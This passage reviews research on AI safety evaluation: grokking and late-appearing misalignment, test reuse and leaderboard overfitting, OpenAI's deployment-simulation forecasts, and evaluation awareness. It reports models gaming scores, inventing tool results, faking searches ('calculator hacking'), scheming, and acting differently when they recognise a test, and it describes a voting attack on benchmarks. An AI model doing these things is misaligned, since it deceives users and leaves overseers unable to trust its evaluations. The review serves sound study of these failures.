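Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Using ten checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), they measured loss on training texts and accuracy on tests of mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. They reported "local" grokking, in which the loss on one group of training texts levelled off and accuracy on related test items rose later, but they found no general jump. The model had memorised many more texts before accuracy rose in mathematics and coding than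 before it rose in the other subjects.

The method makes such delays easy to find. Li and colleagues grouped test items by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, so every group shows a jump by construction. They also concentrated on texts that the model had memorised early, which leaves more time for a jump to follow. And they counted a text as memorised when its loss was low and stable, which can happen before the model has seen the text. This criterion is much weaker than the counterfactual definition in the previous section.

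Their more interesting result concerns the model's internals. OLMoE contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each input through a few of them at every layer. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the routes that different texts took became more alike. Measures of these routes correlated with test accuracy at 0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value, whereas training loss was an unreliable guide. But these correlations were computed from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly. It remains uncertain whether the routes would predict accuracy in another model.

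Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (June 2026) criticised the OLMoE study in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* for fine-tuning each checkpoint before testing it, which makes it hard to attribute the results to pre-training alone. They also objected that the study had no held-out split, and built one from pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if the key phrase from either sentence occurred word for word in the training text, and as held out otherwise.

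In models of 35 to 130 million parameters, accuracy generally reached 80% on the exposed pairs before it did on the held-out pairs. In the 60-million-parameter model, which the researchers studied most closely, the lag was 100 to 900 steps on five kinds of grammar. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the lag. However, phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, and the random splits don't control for that. The five kinds also come from a set of 67. The researchers excluded most of the set because the models learned them too early or too late to measure a lag, or because the method could not handle them.

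A lag of a few hundred steps in a run of 2,000 is also far shorter than a thousandfold delay. The 2026 work therefore supports the modest claim that a language model can do well on familiar examples of a skill somewhat before it does well on new ones. Neither study shows a large model fully memorising the familiar examples, staying near chance on new ones, and then suddenly mastering the skill.

### Do refusals arrive late?

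Researchers do not appear to have demonstrated grokking in refusals, deception or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored to get a high score). There are also good reasons to doubt that safety behaviour would follow the pattern seen in modular addition, where one exact rule covers every case. Refusing harmful requests requires many judgements about context and intent, and people disagree about some of them.

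Varma and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own theory, in which the sharp jump depends on there being only two kinds of circuit, one that memorises and one that generalises. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that differ widely in speed and efficiency, which should produce more gradual change. *Omnigrok* (2022) did find grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a somewhat non-standard set-up. *Position* (2025), a paper on simple models of learning, goes further and interprets grokking as a special case of starting a network from badly chosen values.

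Studies of refusal training mostly show early and gradual change. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse some harmful prompts spreads refusal to others, because the model processes them similarly. In the early and middle stages, refusal also spread to ordinary prompts, and the chance of refusing one reached about 10%. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the circuits behind refusal in Llama-3-8B and found that they drifted gradually during safety training. It followed only the first several checkpoints, so it can't rule out a later jump.

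Some parts of a model's behaviour improve later than others. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), models quickly learned to resist prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. With one of the training methods, wrongful refusals continued to decline, and the best balance between resisting attacks and avoiding wrongful refusals usually came at the end of training. An early test would have overestimated how often the final model wrongly refused requests. This is a reason to retest, but it is ordinary improvement that can be explained without grokking.

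### Misalignment that appears late in training

The closest evidence from safety research concerns models getting worse. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes it hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects. The researchers who first reported this effect compared it to grokking. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) investigated when it appears.

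They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Every few steps, they had each model complete neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had gained 93% of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, but its completions were not significantly worse than the comparison model's. By the end of the run, they were about three points worse. In the seven runs that produced the problem, the last checkpoint without a significant difference came between steps 8 and 36. At that checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the task on average.

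So DeepSeek-V3.1 would have passed a test at step 8, but 32 more steps of the same training made it dangerous. This only loosely resembles grokking, because the whole run was a single pass through the data and the model was already good at writing insecure code on held-out examples before the broader misbehaviour appeared. There may also have been a small real difference at step 8 that was not statistically significant and then grew steadily.

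Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect in both runs, three showed it in one, and seven in neither. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also casts some doubt on whether models can learn the narrow task without the wider damage. It tested different learning schedules and found no strong runs with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. Both results can be true because stopping early usually leaves the training loss a little higher.

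Claims of sudden change need particular care. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on bad and good financial advice. At first, just 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. An abrupt internal change that earlier work had linked to misalignment also did not consistently track the model's behaviour.

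A protective measure can also fail with more training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrained some of a model's internal features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment. The method worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned in longer runs. Those runs used a somewhat different learning-rate schedule, so they were not an exact continuation of the shorter ones. Still, an evaluator who tested only after the first pass would have missed the failure.

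### How far one checkpoint's result reaches

Delayed generalisation can't change a model whose parameters are fixed, so it won't affect a released model that is exactly the checkpoint evaluators tested. The model's score may still mislead for other reasons, such as contamination or new kinds of request. If anyone trains the model further, including a customer who fine-tunes it, the old result applies only to the earlier version, and the new version needs its own test.

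Evaluators who test several checkpoints during training can still miss a dangerous capability, because a model may be learning it even if scores stay near zero at five checkpoints in a row. Nanda's network would have seemed not to be learning at epochs 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, while its general circuit was forming. Consistently high scores may not last either. Varma's networks went from perfect accuracy to almost none when training continued on too little data. These examples show that a flat score can hide important change, but both come from small networks, so they don't indicate how often this happens in large models.

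Measuring a model's internals could help, but only if researchers know what to measure. One candidate is the activation pattern linked to refusal, which Gupta and colleagues found to be weaker when models had tools. But their experiment compared a model's behaviour in two settings, and the pattern would serve as a progress measure only if it changed during training before the refusals did.

A flat score also doesn't mean that a jump is coming. A network's score can stay flat because the task has no pattern the network can find, as with Power's *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, or because of how the data was divided, as in Tian's experiment. So a developer whose model keeps failing a safety test can't count on more of the same training to fix the problem.

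## Does repeated use wear a test out?

A test can lose predictive value even if none of its items enters training data. Developers run it many times while they build a model and use the scores to choose between checkpoints, system prompts and mixtures of training data. Each choice fits the final model a little more closely to the particular items in the test. Keeping the items private does not prevent this, because developers need only the scores to make their choices.

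Researchers commonly select models using the same data on which they report results. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives several well-known examples. One is the official example code for PyTorch, software that many researchers use to train networks. The code scores the network on ImageNet's validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. Researchers usually report their final results on the same images because the organisers withhold the labels of the official test set.

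### Choosing the luckiest checkpoint

Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints that all have a true failure rate of 5%, and runs each on the same 400 items. On average a checkpoint fails 20 items, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. If the results are independent, the best of the 100 usually fails about 10 items, or 2.5%.

A developer who released this checkpoint and reported its score would report half its true failure rate. The checkpoint failed 10 of the 400 test items, but it would fail about 20 of 400 new ones. The usual 95% upper bound for 10 failures in 400 is about 4.2%, still below the true rate of 5%, because the formula is valid only if the checkpoint wasn't chosen for its result.

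Selection in this example makes the estimate less accurate without making the model worse. If the checkpoints really differ, choosing by score also tends to find better ones, so the winning score reflects both real improvement and luck. The example also assumes that the checkpoints fail independently. Checkpoints from one training run are similar and tend to fail the same items, so their scores differ less by chance. If all 100 failed the same 20 items, they would all score 5%.

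Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect by training 36,000 networks on five image and language tasks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a network with randomly chosen settings. They picked one version by its validation score and one by its test score, then compared the two on the test set. Picking by test score raised the score on that set by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the network and the task. The gains were smallest on CIFAR-10, where the researchers had 60,000 images to divide up, and largest on a language task with fewer than 3,000 examples. This pattern is expected because luck affects scores more on smaller tests.

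### When each choice builds on the last

If someone fixes *k* models before seeing any scores, a standard bound limits how far the scores can mislead. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give it in this form for a test with *n* items:

Pr(any of the *k* scores is wrong by more than *ε*) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives *ε* = √(ln(40*k*)/(2*n*)). With 400 items, *ε* is 6.8 percentage points for one model, 10.2 for 100 models and 12.7 for 10,000. These figures are large because the bound has to cover models that fail half the time as well as those that rarely fail. But *ε* grows only as √(ln(*k*)/*n*), so going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 adds just 2.5 points.

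Developers rarely fix their comparisons in advance. They look at one set of scores and then decide what to try next, so the bound no longer applies. Blum and Hardt show how serious this problem can be by describing an attack on a test with hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits *k* sets of random guesses and keeps those that score at least 50%. The final submission answers each item the way most of the kept sets did. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.

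The table gives approximate results for a test with 4,000 items. On new items, each of these submissions would be right 50% of the time.

| Random submissions | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 64% |

Quadrupling the number of submissions, *k*, barely changes the best single score but roughly doubles the false gain from the vote. In this worst case, the error grows as √(*k*/*n*), where *n* is the number of test examples.

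Ordinary model development can have a similar structure to submitting random guesses. A team might try 200 additions to its training data and combine all those that seemed to lower the failure rate slightly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of an analyst who works this way. The simulation used 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no method could truly predict the label more than half the time. The analyst combined 500 variables that seemed to correlate with the label in both the training data and a held-out set of 10,000 examples. The combination scored over 63% on the held-out set.

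### Two ways to limit what scores reveal

Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy that they call a reusable holdout. Developers can use the training data freely, but they can consult the held-out set only through a program, which works as follows:

1. The evaluator sets a threshold, such as four percentage points, and a budget, which is the number of times the program may reveal a held-out score.
2. A developer submits a model, and the program scores it on both the training data and the held-out set.
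3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the training score.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

A developer whose model does equally well on both sets learns only that the scores are close. The program can therefore answer a very large number of queries, as long as few of them come from overfitted models, which do better on the training data than on new data. In the simulation with random labels, the program stopped the analyst from overfitting to the held-out set.

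Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests, in which an accurate score matters only for the best model so far. It needs no training score:

1. The evaluator sets a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. A developer submits a model, and the program calculates its failure rate on the hidden items.
3. If this rate beats the best published rate by more than one step, the program publishes it, rounded to the nearest step.
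4. Otherwise, the program publishes the old best rate again.

Suppose the best published failure rate changes only when a model beats it by a full step, here one percentage point. If that rate is 5%, a model that fails 4.6% of the items gets a reported rate of 5%, and one that fails 3.7% gets 4%. The published rate can fall by a full step only a limited number of times, so even a long series of submissions reveals little about the items. For *k* submissions and *n* items, the worst-case error is of the order of (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with *k*.

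Blum and Hardt ran the voting attack against a hidden set of 4,000 labels. An ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from luck. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The Ladder's top ten differed from Kaggle's by only a few places, and the differences were not statistically significant.

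Neither the reusable holdout nor the Ladder suits a small safety test. In the simulation, the reusable holdout's answers could be wrong by up to four points, too large an error for a model that fails 1% of the time. Reducing the error to half a point would take 64 times as many items, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that sets the step size automatically, but the statistical test it uses assumes that failure rates are not close to zero. On a 400-item safety test, this version would accept a checkpoint as better if the checkpoint fixed two failures and added none.

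The Ladder also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as best. Safety results often include several numbers, such as a failure rate for each kind of harm and a rate of wrongful refusals, and different users weigh them differently. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that these differences can remove much of the Ladder's protection. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed grows with ln(*k*), where *k* is the number of submissions, so it doubles between 100 submissions and 10,000. When the number of criteria is a sufficiently large multiple of ln(*k*), the number of test items needed can grow with √*k*, which increases tenfold over the same range.

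Allouah and Duchi then attacked four public language model benchmarks. They built thousands of mixtures of two existing models, using random rules to decide which model answered each prompt, and combined the promising rules by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a mixture's score on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. In 95% of trials, the final mixture ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones. When the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record, this happened in 49% of trials. These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

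### Rebuilt tests and final rankings

The most direct way to look for wear in an old test is to build a new one the same way and run the same models on it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled images that researchers had been competing on for almost a decade. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order.

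A fall like this can happen because the new sample is unlucky, the new images are harder, or researchers have fitted their models to the old images through years of reuse. Recht and colleagues ruled out bad luck, because a test with 10,000 images should measure accuracy to within about one point. They also argued against reuse. Later models had been tuned more on the old images, so reuse should have made their accuracy fall the most. But the better models fell less, and each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one.

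The remaining explanation is harder images, and an experiment with ImageNet shows how easily these could have ended up in the new test set. The researchers asked paid workers whether each candidate image showed its supposed category. When they chose images that the workers accepted about as often as the originals, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. When they chose the images that the workers accepted most often, it was 2.1 points higher. All the candidate images came from the same pool, and those chosen had correct labels in both cases.

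Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Kaggle contests allow a better check. Contestants see their scores on a public set throughout a contest, and a separate set, used only once, decides the final ranking. Organisers usually split one dataset to make both sets, so uniform inflation would appear as a gap between public and final scores. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared these scores in over one hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

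*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one exception, a physics contest in which a team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. The team came first in the public ranking but eighth in the final one. Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit, whereas a company can run its own safety test as often as it likes.

Results for language models were more mixed. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. They checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. Under time pressure, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected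 from guessing.

The models with the largest drops scored about eight points lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both. Models with similar GSM8K scores dropped by different amounts, so some comparisons between models changed, unlike in the ImageNet study. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k.

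Reuse is only part of the explanation. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems also tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests that some had memorised part of the test. The leading models may have seen the problems too, but could probably have solved them anyway.

### Why rankings often survive

When a new test is simply harder, every model's score falls and the order can stay the same. Reuse can also leave the order intact if it raises all the scores by similar amounts. Fregonara and colleagues found this when they tuned every network on the test set. On three of the five tasks, the eight networks ranked exactly as they did when tuned on the validation set. On the other two, a single pair of adjacent networks swapped places, and the difference between them was well within the noise.

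The ranking was much less stable when the researchers tuned only one network on the test set and its rivals on the validation set. That network rose in the ranking in 18 of 40 cases. A company that has tuned its model on a public safety test for months can therefore overtake a rival that has never used the test.

It is less clear why reuse does so little damage when theory allows for much more. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are unintentionally following the Ladder. Another explanation is that successful models make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance.

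Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a third explanation, that good training strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had AI agents based on Claude develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred rounds of testing on the same validation set. Scores on that set stayed close to scores on held-out data throughout. The researchers then gave a fresh agent the training data and a summary of the strategy in at most 32 tokens, which leaves little room for details of particular test items. The fresh agent matched the original in 38 of 41 cases, by a criterion that allowed a 5% shortfall.

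The agents did just as well when the program told them only whether each model had beaten the previous best. The exact scores had evidently not helped them much, which also fits Blum and Hardt's suggestion.

Bertran and colleagues could also make the agents overfit. They gave the agents direct access to the validation examples, told them to maximise the validation score by any means and, for several tasks, made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Agents often achieved these gains by training on the validation examples. The gains disappeared when a new agent worked from a short summary.

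### Safety tests have less room for error

The reassuring results are mostly about rankings, but a safety evaluator often needs the failure rate. The best CIFAR-10 model in the study by Recht and colleagues kept first place on the new test set while its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Harder images probably caused most of that change, but even a much smaller inflation of scores from reuse would matter when the true failure rate is 1%.

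Selection also distorts low failure rates proportionally more than high ones. The table shows the best of 100 checkpoints that all have the same true failure rate and fail independently.

| True failure rate | Items in the test | Average failures | Typical failures of the best checkpoint | Its apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 60 | 15% |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 10 | 2.5% |
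| 1% | 400 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 76 | 0.8% |

In the third row, there is an 84% chance that at least one checkpoint gets a perfect score. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.75% on that checkpoint's failure rate, below the true rate of 1%. With 10,000 items, the developer would still underestimate the rate, but by only about a quarter.

Safety teams also tend to use more than the score. When a model fails a test, they will usually read the failed items and write training examples that address them. This passes far more information about the items into the model than choosing between finished checkpoints does. Experiments by Bertran and colleagues suggest that the difference matters. Their agents overfitted when given the examples and told to exploit them, but not when given only scores. Anthropic had the same problem when it trained models on scenarios like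 those in its test.

Some features of safety work reduce the risk. Checkpoints from one run probably share most of their failures, so the table overstates how much selecting among them can bias the result. Luck also has much less effect on the best result when a developer runs an expensive test on five candidates than when they run a cheap test on 100.

None of the studies in this section measured how reuse affects a refusal test. In the closest task, one of eight that Bertran and colleagues used, the agents trained a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Its data came from research on making assistants helpful and harmless, and the agents did not overfit to its 5,000 validation examples. But predicting preferences is quite different from estimating how often a model complies with dangerous requests. Such failures may be rare, and the test may have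 only a few hundred items.

A company could measure the effect on its own test by copying Kaggle's design. It would divide the items at random before development, use one half freely, and test the finished model once on the other half. This would take many items. With 1,000 in each half and a failure rate of 1%, luck alone would often produce a gap of 0.4 points between the halves, and the gap would have to reach about 0.9 points to be statistically significant. The company would probably have to combine results from several models to detect an effect that hid half of the failures.

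## How closely do test results match behaviour in real use?

A company that holds back half of its test items still learns only about the kinds of input its staff wrote or collected. Users send other kinds of requests, in other proportions. In June 2026 OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replay users' past conversations using an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. They call this method deployment simulation.

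### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Developers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developers are not yet tracking.
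4. Language-model scorers, called graders, check each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. If they flag 25 replies in 100,000 as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same graders check a sample of the model's real replies, and the developers compare the result with the forecast.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, continuing for several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

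Because the sample is random, nobody has to guess in advance which situations will cause trouble. The simulation's coverage depends mostly on sample size and on how well the audit and graders detect misbehaviour. The same graders produce both the forecast and the result, so if they overlook a certain kind of lie, it will be missing from both and the forecast will look accurate.

### How the forecasts did

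Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the results mainly describe ordinary text chat. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine concern deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

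The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were tested most strictly. The team registered its forecasts publicly before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April 2026. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, tests built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine of the 20 categories, giving 27 cases across the three changes of model. In 13 of the 27, the real rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

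The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremist content. None of the four models had failed any hard prompt on extremism, so that test was saturated and could not predict any change. The paper counts each of these ties as a miss. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right in nine and the hard prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

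The hard prompts could also exaggerate an improvement. The failure rate on those about hate fell more than sevenfold, from 15.9% for GPT-5.1 to 2.1% for GPT-5.2, but the rate in real use only halved. Both methods missed a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, from 53 to 89 replies per 100,000.

### The assumption that nothing will change

Without any simulation, one could simply assume that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model. The team had registered the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat this assumption, but the results did not support that hypothesis.

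They judged each forecast by how probable it made the real outcome. If *K* of *N* real replies show a behaviour and the forecast rate was *p*, the forecast's score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and a lower score is better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average (one-sided *p*-value 0.66). The table gives some of the rates behind that result, in replies per 100,000.

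| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting fabricated facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on the first row, where false statements about tools more than tripled and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. It did worst on the last row, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast there was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

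Common behaviours dominate the average score. Compared with assuming no change, the simulation's forecast for tool results improved the total by 9.7 ten-thousandths, while its forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking worsened it by 10.0 and 5.7. Across all 20 categories, the simulation did worse than the no-change assumption by 6.5. It would still have done worse by 0.8 without calculator hacking, so that miss does not alone explain the result. The simulation had earlier looked better because of a clerical error. The team had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption seem far less accurate than it was.

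The simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine more stable categories. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which rates will change. A developer can still use the simulation as a warning of changes that the no-change assumption can never predict, such as a model starting to misreport its tools three times as often.

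Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 category-model pairs. Most of this correlation comes from the large differences between categories, since fabricated facts are always much more common than extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and real rates, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

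The simulation outperformed rates estimated from the hard prompts in six of nine categories (*p*-value 0.047). The team corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmatory. The hard-prompt method was also a weak comparison because, for each category, it fitted a line with two adjustable numbers to data from only three earlier models.

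### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users' conversations change from one model to the next, or because the simulated product differs from the real one. To separate these causes, the team replayed users' real conversations with GPT-5.4, using the same model to write new replies. Any large difference from the model's real behaviour must then come from the simulated conditions.

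The test conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the tests had imitated the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it. They have not yet shown that the fix improves forecasts for a new release.

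Imperfect conditions also help explain why the simulation was better at predicting whether rates would rise or fall than at predicting the rates themselves. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of hate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates are too low, but a bias that affects both models alike largely cancels out in a comparison.

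Users' conversations changed too. While a single model was in use, the rate of a typical misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Users may not have caused all of this variation, because OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those weeks. The variation is still a reason to replay the most recent conversations available.

Realistic conditions are much harder to recreate when a model uses tools. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and websites. Restoring all of these to their original state is often impossible, and running an untested model on the live versions could cause the harm that developers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff. The simulator could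 consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

A GPT-5.4-based judge then compared a real continuation of each session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra resources, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the error rate was 49.5%, about what random guessing would produce. That is encouraging, although a more capable judge, or the candidate model itself, might detect differences that this one missed.

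### What outsiders can do with public data

Only the developer has private conversation logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue that governments, safety organisations and independent researchers also need ways to see how models behave under realistic conditions. One possible source is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

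Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The replay forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is a respectable result for conversations that were two or three years old, but an outside auditor who used this method to rank two models would be wrong more than a third of the time.

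Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect deception. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error on the deception categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because its users were talking to ChatGPT.

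### Failures too rare to appear

Deployment simulation can't reveal a failure that none of the replayed conversations provokes. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations. The same arithmetic as for the 500 clean results gives about a 9.5% chance of seeing this at least once in a million replays. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million replays. A service that handled a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures.

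Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous kinds of conversation more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose a failure happens only in conversations about computer security, which make up 1% of real use, and occurs in one in 100,000 of them. If security conversations make up half of a million replays, about five failures should appear. The developer divides five by 500,000 and multiplies by 1% to get the overall rate of one in ten million. But this works only if someone knows which kinds of conversation are dangerous, and random sampling was supposed to avoid having to guess that.

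Past conversations also don't include uses that only the new model makes possible. If the old model could not send payments, no replay will show the new one sending a payment without permission. The attacks in old logs also target the old model. For these risks, developers still need tests that deliberately put a model under pressure.

The automated audit, which looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, has a similar limit. It found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The team calculates that this rules out any new kind more common than about three in 100,000, provided that the audit always detects something that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for that assumption is a single case, in which the audit found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model with which it first appeared.

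### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. If a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and then behaves differently, the safety evaluation may be unreliable.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The monitors also looked for what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model, whether or not it thinks it is in a test.

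| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

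At the rates in the first column, a model that behaved well only when it judged an input to be a test could behave well in almost every traditional evaluation and in about one real conversation in 20. No one has shown that GPT-5.2 does this. The detector answered a direct question about a finished transcript, and it relied heavily on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. A model in the middle of a task may not judge whether an input is a test.

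The second column suggests that GPT-5.2 often doesn't mention that it is being tested. In eight of the 15 tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues an aim its developers would reject, it never mentioned an alignment test, although the detector recognised nearly every transcript as a test. More than half of the transcripts came from one scenario about sabotaging a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 44% of those, which accounts for most of the 26.8% average across all transcripts.

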